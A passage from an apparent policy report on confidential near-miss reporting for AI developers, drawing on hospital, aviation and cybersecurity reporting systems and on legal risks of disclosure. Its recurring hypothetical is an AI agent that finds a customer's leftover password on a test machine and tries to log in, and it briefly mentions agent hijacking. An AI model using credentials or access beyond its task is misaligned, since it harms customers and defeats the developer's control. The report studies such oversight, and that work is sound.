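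The researchers disputed this. Korbak said OpenAI had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI itself had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the three said in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In the letter, the three also said they feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, had discouraged staff from speaking openly about safety.

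The public record does not settle which account is right. OpenAI may have had a good reason that it could not disclose without revealing the same sensitive information. The case is relevant because Korbak was discussing an incident with an outside organisation that his employer had invited in, and he says he lost his job over how he did it. This was not a near-miss report to a confidential body, but an employee who wrote to a body her employer had never approved would have even less protection. She could be deterred even if she doubted the researchers, because on OpenAI's own account an employee can lose her job over how she handles information.

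Whistleblower laws address accusations of wrongdoing by an employer, but someone who reports a near-miss may have no complaint against the company. California's SB 53 relies partly on whistleblowers, but it does not cover blocked logins, so an employee who disclosed one would not be exposing a failure to report. She could be passing on confidential information about an event that her employer had handled lawfully and well.

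The more promising arrangement is for the developer to give permission in advance, by signing an agreement with the receiving body. The agreement would allow named groups of staff to report near-misses, specify what they must leave out, and bar the company from disciplining anyone who follows the rules. Airline pilots are evidently willing to report through a channel that involves their employer, since those near Reagan airport used the airline programmes far more than ASRS. The company would still have to consent, but only once, before it knew what its employees would report. Executives who expect few embarrassing events may agree to that more readily than they would agree to report a particular one.

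Employees' reports would be most useful alongside the company's own. Wei and Heim cite research estimating that the FAA's reporting systems captured 91% of aircraft collisions with birds and other animals. Most of the reports came through one main system, but at least ten other sources contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that had also come from elsewhere. Nobody has much reason to hide a bird strike, so AI reporting probably can't match the 91%, but it could more easily copy the use of overlapping sources.

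Suppose a developer reports 40 near-misses in a year and its employees separately report 20, of which 10 are also on the company's list. If the employees' 20 were a fair sample of all near-misses, the company would have reported about half of all near-misses, and the true total would be about 80. The sample is probably not fair, because people are more likely to report events that alarmed them. But those are the events to check first if the body wants to know whether a company is withholding its worst cases.

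## How many incidents hospital reporting systems miss

A body that receives 1,000 reports a year cannot tell from them whether 1,200 events happened or 100,000. To find out, it needs a second record that exists whether or not anyone files a report. Near Reagan airport that record was radar, and on offshore platforms it was inspectors' citations. In hospitals it is patients' medical records, where staff routinely write down treatments, test results and complications. Researchers can search those records for harm and then check how much of it anyone reported.

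### Searching patients' records

Reviewers take a random sample of patients, look in their records for harm caused by medical care, and ask the hospital whether it has a report of each event. The capture rate is the percentage of these events for which the hospital has a report.

Reading every page of every record takes a long time, so reviewers look for clues called triggers, such as an abnormal test result, an order to stop a medicine or the use of an antidote. *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) describes a method in which two or three trained reviewers, usually nurses and pharmacists, search for these triggers. A trigger does not prove that anything went wrong, so the reviewers read further. If a patient on a blood thinner received an antidote, for example, they find out whether she bled and how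 badly. A doctor then checks their conclusion.

The result depends on what the reviewers count as harm. Classen and colleagues counted any unintended physical injury from medical care, preventable or not, that required extra monitoring, treatment or hospitalisation, or that killed the patient. An unavoidable drug reaction therefore counts as a missed event if nobody reported it, even though a nurse might reasonably have seen nothing to report.

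The method also works poorly for near-misses. If a pharmacist notices a wrong dose before it reaches the patient, the patient's record may look normal. The capture rates below are therefore rates for harm. Staff seem less willing to report near-misses than harm, so the rate for near-misses is probably lower.

### What hospitals' own systems caught

The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services has twice measured what share of harmful events hospital reporting systems capture among patients on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people. The first study took a random sample of 780 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008. Nurses and medical coders picked out 420 cases for doctors to review, and the doctors found 302 harmful events. The office described each event to the hospital where it had happened and asked for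 any report of it. Hospitals replied about 293 events and had reports of 40, or about 14%, according to the office's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012).

All 189 hospitals that replied had a reporting system, but staff had reported only two of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled a patient. The unreported events included four deaths from bleeding after treatment with blood thinners. With so few events, the true reporting rate for such serious harm could be anywhere from about 1% to 35%. The HHS Office of Inspector General acknowledged that it might have missed some reports, because it asked for them two years after the events and hospitals may have lost them or been reluctant to release them.

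Classen and colleagues found an even lower rate when they compared three ways of detecting harm among 795 patients admitted to three large hospitals in October 2004. Of the 393 events detected, record review found 354, an automated search of discharge codes found 35, and the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems found four, or 1%. All three hospitals had invested heavily in patient safety, so lack of interest does not explain the result.

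Of the four reported events, two prolonged the patient's stay and two did permanent harm, according to a breakdown published by American Medical News (2011). Record review also found four deaths and 14 cases in which staff had to intervene to save the patient's life, and the voluntary systems had recorded none of these. Some of those systems may have been meant only for "sentinel events", unexpected events that cause death or serious injury. That could explain why they missed so much minor harm, but not why they missed the deaths and life-threatening cases.

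The HHS Office of Inspector General repeated the national study with patients who left hospital in October 2018. Its report, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025), found that hospitals had missed about half of the harm events. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospitals captured 94 of 266 events (35%) and missed 49%. The inspector general could not tell whether hospitals had captured the remaining 16%, so the capture rate was between 35% and 51%.

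| Patients | Harmful events traced | What counted as captured | Events captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three leading hospitals, October 2004 | 393 | A voluntary report | 4 (1%) |
| National Medicare sample, October 2008 | 293 | An entry in an incident reporting system | 40 (14%) |
| National Medicare sample, October 2018 | 266 | An entry in any reporting or surveillance system | 94 (35%), with another 16% unclear |

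The rise from 14% does not show that staff had become more willing to report. Hospitals may instead have become better at searching for harm themselves. According to Fierce Healthcare, they had flagged 54% of the captured events by reviewing medical records and 40% through real-time monitoring of patients. An AI developer could similarly scan its agents' logs for blocked actions instead of waiting for an engineer to report one.

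### Reports that leave the hospital

These capture rates measure how often hospitals recorded events in their own systems. A body that collects reports from AI developers would also depend on the developers telling it what they know. The inspector general's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) examined whether hospitals reported the 94 captured events externally. CMS is the federal agency that runs Medicare.

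Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 events they had captured, and the hospitals reported five of those. They voluntarily reported seven of the other 79 to accreditors, states, professional groups and others who could learn from the events. Outsiders therefore heard about 12 events, which is 13% of those captured and less than 5% of the 266 in the sample.

Hospitals reported a third of the events they were required to report and 9% of the others, which gives some support to the case for a legal duty to report. But the numbers are small and the two groups contained different kinds of event. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General, hospitals also did not tell state authorities about two events that contributed to patients' deaths and two that caused permanent harm, even though they were required to.

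Hospitals reported four of the nine infections covered by federal rules and one of the eight events covered by state rules. The federal rules carry a 1% payment penalty for hospitals that do not routinely report. Confusion seems to explain part of the shortfall. Staff at one hospital did not report an infection because they thought the patient had arrived with it, although it had developed more than three days later. The inspector general also counted events as unreported when hospitals could not say whether they had reported them.

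The 12 reports do not include any that hospitals sent to patient safety organisations, American medicine's closest equivalent to the proposed AI body. These organisations receive reports of harm and near-misses from hospitals, analyse them together and send back recommendations. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), part of HHS, oversees these organisations and publishes standard definitions and forms so that they can combine reports from different hospitals.

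The inspector general left these reports out because a 2005 law protects them. Congress had considered such protection for several years as a way to encourage voluntary reporting, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Health Care Quality*. That protection also makes it hard to check whether hospitals report. An AI body that promised equally strong confidentiality would have the same difficulty unless its rules let an auditor compare the reports it received with developers' own records.

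### NASA's system for veterans' hospitals

Medicine has also tried copying the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) directly. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs more than 150 medical facilities, wanted what NASA calls an "honest broker" to receive reports from its staff. The VA signed an agreement with NASA in May 2000, and the two agencies launched the Patient Safety Reporting System nationwide in April 2002.

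The system closely followed aviation's design, with NASA removing names from each report and mailing the identification strip back to the reporter. Staff could report close calls, serious injuries and deaths, or suggest ways to make care safer. According to NASA's *What is the PSRS?*, NASA sent bulletins about serious hazards to the whole VA system.

Few people used the VA's reporting system. In *Evaluation of the Veterans Health Administration's National Patient Safety Program* (2009), the VA's inspector general counted about 750 reports from fiscal years 2002 to 2007, fewer than one per facility per year. The system cost more than $11 million over the same period, or roughly $15,000 per report. The inspector general suggested that the VA consider eliminating it.

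VA staff were willing to report to the department's internal system, which its National Center for Patient Safety ran and which was also confidential and non-punitive. Since 2000 it had received 154,000 safety reports or close calls, and more than 400,000 events in four common categories, such as falls and bad reactions to drugs. The centre's director defended the NASA system as a "safety valve" for people who would not report any other way. If many of the 750 reports came from such people, the NASA system could have been worth keeping despite the small number. But the VA could see only de-identified accounts, so it would have struggled to tell whether its internal system already held the same events.

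The internal system had the advantage of being part of staff's normal work, and people at the same hospital could investigate and fix the problem. It also gave reporters more feedback. The Institute of Medicine's *Patient Safety* (2004) compared eight federal systems for collecting patient safety information and found that the NASA system involved the least follow-up. That system sent reporters a letter confirming receipt. The internal system required prompt feedback to the reporter and, if the event was serious enough, an investigation. This is some evidence that people report more when they can see a result, although convenience could explain much of the difference.

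The NASA system also roughly tests something aviation never did, which is whether people will report to a neutral collector without a regulator's waiver. NASA promised VA staff confidentiality, but the system had no equivalent of the FAA's promise to waive a pilot's penalty. A nurse who had made a mistake therefore had less reason to file than a pilot who had strayed into controlled airspace. The test is imperfect, because VA staff already had a well-used alternative, while most AI developers have no outside channel. Still, NASA's independence and its record of protecting pilots' identities were not enough to attract many reports.

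The internal system received far more reports, but this did not ensure that hospitals fixed the problems they found. VA hospitals had carried out more than 10,000 investigations into the causes of events, and most investigations produced a plan to prevent a repeat. The National Center for Patient Safety rated a sample of the planned actions between October 2004 and June 2008 and judged 52% weak and 23% strong. The centre could advise hospitals but had no authority over them.

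Removing identities from reports caused problems inside the VA too. The centre's national database contained no names of patients or staff, so safety managers at some hospitals kept a second set of records for their own reviews. Officials who asked about particular kinds of mistake, such as surgery on the wrong part of the body, had difficulty tracing the data to a hospital. The inspector general suggested adding the identities of patients and hospitals. The centre's staff replied that they did not need patients' details to understand an event and had to protect the people who reported.

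NASA still offers its *Patient Safety Reporting System* to private and federal medical facilities by prior arrangement, according to the system's website, though parts of the site are unavailable while NASA revises it.

### England's million reports

England and Wales built a much larger, national system. The British government set up the National Patient Safety Agency in July 2001, after an influential report on how the health service could learn from its failures (Williams and Osborn, 2006, *The development of the National Reporting and Learning System*). The agency began introducing its National Reporting and Learning System in late 2003. Within a few years the system had more than a million reports, mostly from hospitals.

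Sari and colleagues compared one hospital's routine incident reports with its patients' case notes to test how complete the reports were. According to a University of York summary, routine reporting considerably understated the number and severity of incidents. The national system depended on reports like these, so its data could be biased no matter how many reports it collected. In one comparison from that period, reporting systems detected only about 6% of the harmful events found by a systematic review of records.

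A million reports can still reveal hazards that nobody had noticed, but, as with ASRS, the total is a poor measure of safety. In the American study of 2012, hospital administrators worried that incomplete reporting could direct money to the wrong problems. A patient's fall happens at one moment and is easier to notice than a blood clot, which develops over days. A hospital that set priorities by counting reports might therefore spend too much on preventing falls and too little on preventing clots.

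Comparing hospitals by their totals has the same problem. In *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) found that, in the English system, obstetrics and gynaecology reported the most events that did no harm. As with the oil companies' reports of equipment failures, the totals cannot show whether those departments had more such events or reported them more fully. A regulator that penalised high totals would discourage thorough reporting.

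How much anyone learns from incident reports also depends on what the hospital does with them. *Incident reporting and patient safety*, a *BMJ* editorial published alongside the study by Sari and colleagues, argued that local reporting systems should be part of a wider strategy for making care safer, but warned that managing claims and complaints can dominate these systems in practice.

The York summary recommends that health organisations regularly review a sample of patients' notes, which would let them estimate what their reports leave out. Similarly, an independent reviewer could read a random sample of an AI developer's agent logs, but only the developer can currently grant access to them.

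### Why staff do not report

In the hospital studies, the most common explanation for unreported events was that staff did not think the event was something to report. People who want a confidential AI body generally assume that the reason is fear. For the 2012 study, administrators at each hospital explained why staff had not reported the events that reviewers found. They said that 62% of all events, counting those that were reported, went unreported because staff did not see them as reportable. Staff might have seen no error, expected the side effect or thought the harm was minor. Another 25% were of a type that staff commonly reported but had not reported this time, perhaps because they were busy or thought a colleague would do it.

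On these figures, most harm would still have gone unreported if staff had reported everything they recognised as reportable, because the capture rate would have risen from 14% to only 38%. However, the explanations for why staff didn't report came from administrators, who may not have known that their staff were afraid, or may not have wanted to admit it. The figures therefore probably understate how often fear stopped staff from reporting.

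The 2025 study found similar reasons. According to TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported*, staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm, and could not distinguish another 20% from the patient's underlying disease. For 16%, reporting was not standard practice at the hospital. Some hospitals, for example, recorded only deaths and serious injuries, so an event could be reportable at one hospital but not another.

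Judging by the reasons hospitals gave, staff probably left events unreported more because they did not recognise them as reportable than because they expected nothing to change. Lean Blog's *Hospitals Still Miss Half of Patient Harm Events* (2026), by the management consultant Mark Graban, cites research by Ethan Burris that identifies fear and futility as the two main reasons employees do not speak up. Graban thinks the 2025 findings point more to futility. Of the 48 captured events for which the inspector general had enough information, hospitals had investigated only 17, and only 11 of those investigations led to an improvement. This could well discourage staff from reporting again.

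Clear instructions seem to help. In the 2012 study, staff had reported every patient fall in the sample, and hospitals' safety work often focused on falls. Staff had reported only one of 17 events involving catheters, such as infections, even though such events are a common cause of harm. Falls are also much easier to notice than developing infections, so instructions do not explain the whole difference. The inspector general interviewed administrators at 34 hospitals, and none of those hospitals kept a list of events that staff had to report.

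The inspector general recommended in 2012 that federal agencies create such a list, and in 2025 that they agree on common definitions of harm. The second recommendation was still open in 2026. Automated monitoring can also find events that staff do not recognise. The VA's inspector general cited several studies in which computers detected many times more potential harm than staff had reported, although review showed that some of it was not harm.

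An engineer at an AI developer who sees agents run into blocked connections every day may come to treat them as normal and not report them, as a nurse does with a familiar side effect. A promise not to punish the company would not help her recognise the one that matters, but a list of reportable events with worked examples might, especially if the receiving body told developers what it had learned from earlier reports.

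## What companies share and withhold through cybersecurity centres

Companies that exchange information about cyberattacks are probably the closest comparison to frontier AI developers. Many of them are rivals, employ lawyers, and have trade secrets and share prices to protect. They also deal with much the same events as a developer whose AI agent tries a stolen password. For more than twenty years they have been able to report such events in confidence to centres that cannot punish them. If they report their own failures, AI developers might too. The record suggests that some companies readily share what they know about attackers, but many hide the attacks that succeeded against them.

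### How an ISAC works

An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) collects reports of threats from companies in one sector and passes them on to the others. According to the *Operating Rules* of FS-ISAC, the centre for banks and other financial firms, only regulated financial firms and their trade associations can become full members. FS-ISAC's *2024 Membership Benefits* explains that a member's tier depends on its industry and size. The tier determines how many of its staff get accounts and whether an automatic data feed costs extra.

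Suppose fraudsters email a bank's employees a link to a fake login page. The bank's security staff send the details to FS-ISAC, where software extracts the technical clues, such as the page's web address, and checks them against earlier reports. FS-ISAC then sends an alert to other members, who can block the address. The alert does not name the bank unless the bank agrees.

The bank also marks its report with a colour that controls who may see it:

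- **Red:** only the recipients the bank specifies.
- **Amber:** staff at member firms who need the information, and contractors who are bound to keep it confidential.
- **Green:** members, other firms in the field and trusted government partners, but not the public.
- **White:** anyone.

A report without a marking counts as amber. Firms that leave FS-ISAC must still respect the markings.

FS-ISAC bars regulators from its channels, although it can admit particular staff who need the information to protect their own agency's systems. It also shares nothing with government partners without the sender's explicit permission. But a court can order FS-ISAC or a member to hand over confidential information. Whoever receives the order should try to give advance notice so that the affected firms can ask for a protective order. Offshore oil companies get much stronger protection from SafeOCS, because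 nobody can obtain its reports by subpoena.

Employees send these reports, and their own motives matter too. *To share or not to share* (Mermoud, Keupp and colleagues, 2019) studied 262 members of an ISAC to test whether their sharing was related to their attitudes, trust in others, the effort involved and what they expected in return, and found significant associations. FS-ISAC gives active contributors one small reward by considering their record of sharing when they apply to join the committees that set its threat levels. It also lets a member firm obtain everything its employees have written in its chat system, which may make employees careful about discussing their employer's mistakes.

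### Signs of an attack and accounts of a failure

When a bank shares the address of a fake login page, it reveals a lot about the fraudsters but very little about itself. Sharing the address takes almost no effort, and other banks may share information in return. In the decision rule described earlier, the possible loss (*L*) and the cost of reporting (*c*) are both small.

The case would be different if an employee had typed her password into the page and the fraudsters had used it to copy customers' files. A full account would explain why the bank's systems accepted the stolen password, how long the intruders stayed and why nobody noticed. Other banks could learn more from this account than from the page's address, but a customer's lawyer could also use it against the bank. An article on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, notes that organisations may fear for their reputation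 if they reveal attacks that they failed to avoid and handled less well than they would have liked.

FS-ISAC asks members for accounts of incidents, and its list of useful submissions includes network intrusions, data breaches and lessons learned. But members submit information voluntarily, so a bank can send only the web address involved in an incident.

A near-miss report from an AI developer would be more like a full account of a breach than a warning about an attacker's address. If the developer's own agent tried to log in to a customer's database, no outside attacker was involved, and the most useful details concern the developer's model and its staff's mistakes. An AI exchange could therefore receive plenty of material about outside threats, such as the hidden commands hackers use to hijack agents, without learning much about how developers lose control of their own systems. Leading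 AI developers already share some information through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, where the same distinction between outside threats and developers' own failures applies.

### A few members contribute most of the material

Even the less embarrassing kind of information comes mostly from a small minority. *Efficient Collective Action for Tackling Time-Critical Cybersecurity Threats* (Gillard, Percia David and colleagues, 2022) examines a threat-sharing platform run by Luxembourg's computer emergency centre, which is open to a wider range of organisations than an ISAC. In February 2022 the platform had 1,908 organisations. Ten had contributed two-thirds of its 39,639 threat reports, and one had contributed almost a fifth. About 75% had contributed nothing to the wider community, though some may have shared information in private groups that the researchers could not see.

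The US government's Automated Indicator Sharing programme (AIS) had even fewer contributors in its early years. CISA, the federal civilian cybersecurity agency, started AIS in 2016 so that companies and agencies could exchange technical signs of attacks, called indicators, automatically and free of charge. A 2015 law shielded companies from liability for sharing them. Yet only two of the 188 participants shared any indicators with CISA in 2017, and nine of 252 did so in 2018, according to *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020), a report by the inspector general's office at the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA.

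This looks like free-riding, but some participants also had incompatible file formats, and others wanted training in how to send information back. CISA had no staff working only on AIS, and by 2018 the AIS manager spent just 20% of her time on it. Of 17 participants who gave the inspector general their views, 11 said the indicators lacked the context needed to decide what to do.

Participation then fell sharply, as shown in the figures below from DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). The second column includes both companies and government bodies.

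| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The inspector general had reported in 2024 on the fall between 2020 and 2022. The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report* quotes explanations for it. CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors, and it had stopped promoting AIS in May 2022 without explanation. One major organisation found out about the programme only through its own research. A federal agency that had supplied most of the indicators also stopped sharing them because of security concerns about transferring the data. Fear of punishment is not among these explanations, so the collapse is better evidence of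 neglect than of companies' reluctance to report.

The recovery in 2024 was mostly due to one company, a cybersecurity platform that joined that March. It supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the federal collection. The platform passes on data that its customers contribute, so its indicators may come from many organisations. A company that monitored AI developers' agents could similarly forward records of blocked actions to a receiving body.

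Relying on a few contributors is less of a problem for cyberattacks than it would be for AI near-misses. Criminals often send the same fake login page to many banks, so if one bank keeps quiet, another can report it. A large security company may also see attacks on thousands of customers. Gillard and colleagues found that participants finished describing threats faster as more organisations took part, even though contributions were very uneven. But if an AI developer keeps quiet about a blocked login in its own test, no other company can report it.

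### Attacks that companies keep to themselves

Researchers rarely have a full list of cyberattacks to compare with the reports. The FBI obtained one when it gained access to the systems of Hive, a criminal group that broke into organisations' computers and demanded ransoms. Hive had targeted more than 1,500 organisations in over 80 countries. The FBI found that only about 20% of the victims had reported to law enforcement, according to *Breaking the Silence in Cyberspace* (P'ng, 2025).

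This is a capture rate for serious harm, and most victims must have known about the attack because the criminals demanded money. Failure to recognise an event, the main reason hospitals gave for missing reports, can therefore explain little of the under-reporting here. But victims may have had special reasons to avoid the police, such as a plan to pay the ransom, and the figure covers only one criminal group's victims.

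Other estimates are similar but rest on weaker evidence. Eric Goldstein, a CISA official, said in 2021 that the agency believed only about a quarter of ransomware intrusions were reported. The FBI thinks the complaints it receives represent about 12% of cybercrime, a figure that covers crimes against individuals as well as companies. A former FBI official who had worked on ransomware said companies did not want to cooperate "nine out of 10 times". P'ng notes that existing data do not allow a precise estimate of how much goes unreported.

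Goldstein's estimate is especially relevant because CISA's position is close to that of the proposed AI body. CISA has no general power to punish a company for being hacked, and it can protect voluntary reports from public disclosure. However, companies could also have reported to the FBI instead, or told nobody for reasons unrelated to punishment. Government agencies generally say companies stay silent because they fear public disclosure and damage to their business. Companies also expect an investigation to take up their time, doubt they will get much in return, or do not know which agency to contact.

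Stock market evidence suggests that companies hide the more damaging attacks. In *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (2018), Amir, Levi and Livne compared attacks that listed companies disclosed voluntarily with attacks that companies withheld but outsiders later discovered. In the month an attack became known, the company's shares fell by about 0.7% if it had disclosed the attack and by about 3.6% if it had withheld it.

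Amir, Levi and Livne concluded that managers disclosed the milder attacks and withheld the more severe ones. Investors' reaction to the concealment itself could also explain part of the larger fall in share price. The sample cannot include attacks that nobody discovered, so the study does not show what proportion of all attacks companies hide. Still, its result matches what the decision rule predicts for a company that reports minor events and withholds its worst one.

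Amir, Levi and Livne also estimated that managers disclose an attack when investors already think there is about a 40% chance that one has happened. If investors do not suspect an attack, a company loses very little by staying silent. As their suspicion grows, the share price already reflects part of the bad news, so disclosure does less further damage. Investors would normally have no reason to suspect a blocked login inside an AI developer's test. A report made in confidence should not move the share price, which is the main reason to hope that a receiving body would learn of more incidents than investors do. But the companies that hid attacks from the FBI and CISA could have reported them in confidence too.

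Official advice to disclose had little effect. In 2011 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, advised listed companies to disclose cyber incidents. According to a former Justice Department official whom P'ng cites, companies typically responded with "generic risk factors" rather than details of specific incidents. The SEC adopted formal reporting rules in 2023, but these apply only to incidents that matter to investors.

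### Why Congress replaced voluntary reports with a duty

In 2022 Congress decided that voluntary reports were not enough and passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which requires companies in sectors such as energy, finance and health care to report serious cyber incidents to CISA. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) traces the change to concerns after two major attacks. In the SolarWinds attack, hackers hid malicious code in updates to widely used software. In the other, ransomware led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a major fuel pipeline. Fears of attacks linked to Russia's invasion of Ukraine added to the urgency.

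Companies covered by CIRCIA will have to report a substantial incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. The reports will go privately to CISA. According to R Street's *Federal Cyber Incident and Breach Reporting* (2022), the act also includes anonymity and liability protections for companies. CIRCIA therefore makes reporting mandatory while including some of the features that supporters of confidential reporting want.

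The duty has not yet taken effect because CISA first has to decide who must report and what. It published a proposed rule in April 2024 but missed its October 2025 deadline for the final one. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that many of the comments on the proposal asked for a narrower scope, less work for companies and a closer fit with other federal rules. A shutdown at the Department of Homeland Security caused further delay. The final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still pending on 10 November. Until the rule takes effect, CISA can require reports only from federal civilian agencies and must ask companies to volunteer them.

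Part of the difficulty is fitting a new reporting duty around the dozens that already exist. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said in Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) that "a lot of attention" had gone into this. If a federal law on AI incidents took as long as CIRCIA to come into force, developers' reporting would stay voluntary for more than four years after Congress had decided that voluntary reports were inadequate.

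P'ng argues that even the finished rule will be inadequate because it leaves out companies in other sectors and does not send reports to the FBI. He would extend the duty to report across the private and public sectors, and have companies report to the FBI and CISA jointly. He compares this to public health surveillance, because an attack on one organisation can spread to others. The comparison works for an AI agent that exploits a weakness many companies share. But companies would probably be less candid if their reports went to criminal investigators.

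CIRCIA's threshold of a "substantial" incident would also exclude most near-misses. Some older rules are broader. When electric utilities identify certain attempted cyberattacks, for example, they have to tell the Department of Energy by the end of the next day, according to R Street. So a government can require companies to report failed attempts, although the rule is not evidence of how many of those attempts utilities report.

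### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The US government has also tried investigating cyber incidents through the Cyber Safety Review Board, which had no power to demand evidence or punish companies. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and it began work in 2022. Its members came from federal agencies and private companies, and were supposed to study major cyber incidents much as the NTSB studies air crashes. But the board lacked the NTSB's power to issue subpoenas, and the Department of Homeland Security unsuccessfully asked Congress to grant it.

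The board's best-known investigation concerned Microsoft. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to forge login credentials and read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The State Department noticed the intrusion and told Microsoft.

The board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) says that Microsoft cooperated fully. The board also drew on evidence from other companies, researchers and victims. It concluded that the intrusion was preventable and called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate". It also found that Microsoft had published a likely explanation of how the key was stolen and later realised that it had no evidence for part of it. Microsoft corrected the explanation in March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly.

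After the review, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every issue the board had raised, and Microsoft tied part of its senior executives' pay to progress on security. The board had no power to punish Microsoft, so this is good evidence that a company may be open with such an investigator and act on its findings.

But Microsoft had little to gain by refusing to cooperate. The attack was already public, its victims included a member of the cabinet, and the federal government was one of Microsoft's largest customers. A refusal would also have become public. None of this applies to a blocked login that only the developer knows about. The board also owed much of its influence to publishing a report that named Microsoft, and a confidential near-miss body would promise not to publish such reports.

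In January 2025, soon after President Trump took office, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of the board and of its other advisory committees. The board had not finished investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies. It was easy to close because it was created by executive order rather than by law. An AI body set up the same way could close while it still held developers' reports, so a cautious company would want to know who would take charge of them before submitting any.

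## Whether a promise of no penalty can be kept

A receiving body with no power to punish an AI developer cannot stop regulators, prosecutors, shareholders or injured customers from acting against the company, and a candid report would give them evidence. A promise of no penalty therefore offers little protection unless the law keeps the report from them or limits how they can use it.

Suppose a developer reports the blocked login in March. The developer explains that staff left a customer's real password on the test machine, that the agent found it and tried to log in, and that an engineer had warned about leftover passwords in January. The customer lost nothing, so it has little to sue over. But if another agent finds another leftover password in October and copies the customer's files, the March report would help the customer prove negligence, because it shows that the company had known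 about the problem for months. A court might also award extra damages as punishment.

The developer might put the chance of such a second event at 5%, and expect the report to raise its chance of then losing a $500 million lawsuit by 20 percentage points. With these invented figures, the report's expected cost is $5 million. If writing the report led the company to clear out its old passwords, and this cut the chance of a second event to 1%, the expected cost would fall to $1 million. The true figure may be lower, because the company's logs and emails could prove the same knowledge without the report.

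American evidence law does little to support a promise of no penalty. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally bars a plaintiff from using repairs made after an injury to prove negligence, but it does not cover repairs a company made after a near-miss and before the injury.

### How a confidential report could get out

A lawsuit is the most direct way a report could be used against the developer that filed it. In the United States, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery, and can subpoena them from outsiders, including the body that received the report. A confidentiality contract does not override a court order, though a judge can restrict who sees the documents. NASA's aviation safety reporting program has little to hand over because it keeps neither names nor original reports. An AI body could do the same, but the developer would still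 have its own copy of the report and the logs it was based on.

Companies often ask lawyers to run an investigation so that legal privilege will protect it, but this does not always work. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on the bank's 2019 data breach, because the bank would have wanted a similar report for business reasons anyway. Privilege also protects only what a company tells its lawyers, not the underlying facts. The lawyers' analysis is the most useful document to share with an outside body, but also the riskiest, because the company usually gives up the privilege by sharing it.

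Government agencies can demand documents without suing first and pass them on. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, may share material it has subpoenaed with other law enforcement agencies that promise to keep it confidential. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would let one state learn from a danger reported in another, but a developer that trusted New York would also have to trust every other state on the platform.

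If the body that receives the reports is a federal agency, anyone can ask for its records under the Freedom of Information Act. The agency can refuse to release confidential business information, and since a 2019 Supreme Court decision it has not had to show that release would cause substantial competitive harm. A private body such as SAFE, the proposed AI exchange, is outside the act. But if SAFE gave a copy of a report to one of its government observers, that copy could become a public record.

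Companies that sell shares to the public must also tell investors about important risks. OpenAI was preparing its first share offering in June 2026 when several states subpoenaed it over the safety of ChatGPT's users (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*). Anthropic filed for its own offering in October. A single blocked login would rarely matter to investors, but a company can mislead them by describing a danger as hypothetical when it has already appeared.

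Google had something close to a near-miss in 2018, when it discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data to outside app developers. It found no evidence of misuse, fixed the flaw and did not announce it. The *Wall Street Journal* revealed the flaw months later, along with an internal memo warning that disclosure would attract regulators. Shareholders sued Google's parent company, Alphabet, for not disclosing the flaw, and the memo became evidence even though the flaw had no known victim. In 2021 a federal appeals court let part of the case proceed because Alphabet had told investors that its risks had not materially changed, and in 2024 Alphabet settled for $350 million.

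Under SafeOCS's confidentiality law, officials who release companies' data can be sent to prison. That may deter them, but it would not bring back the customers a developer lost because of a leak.

### The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas

AI developers saw an example of these risks in summer 2026, when the FTC opened an investigation into possible consumer protection violations. Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the investigation came amid scrutiny of security incidents the companies had not previously disclosed. The agency subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in October, as a spokesperson confirmed in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

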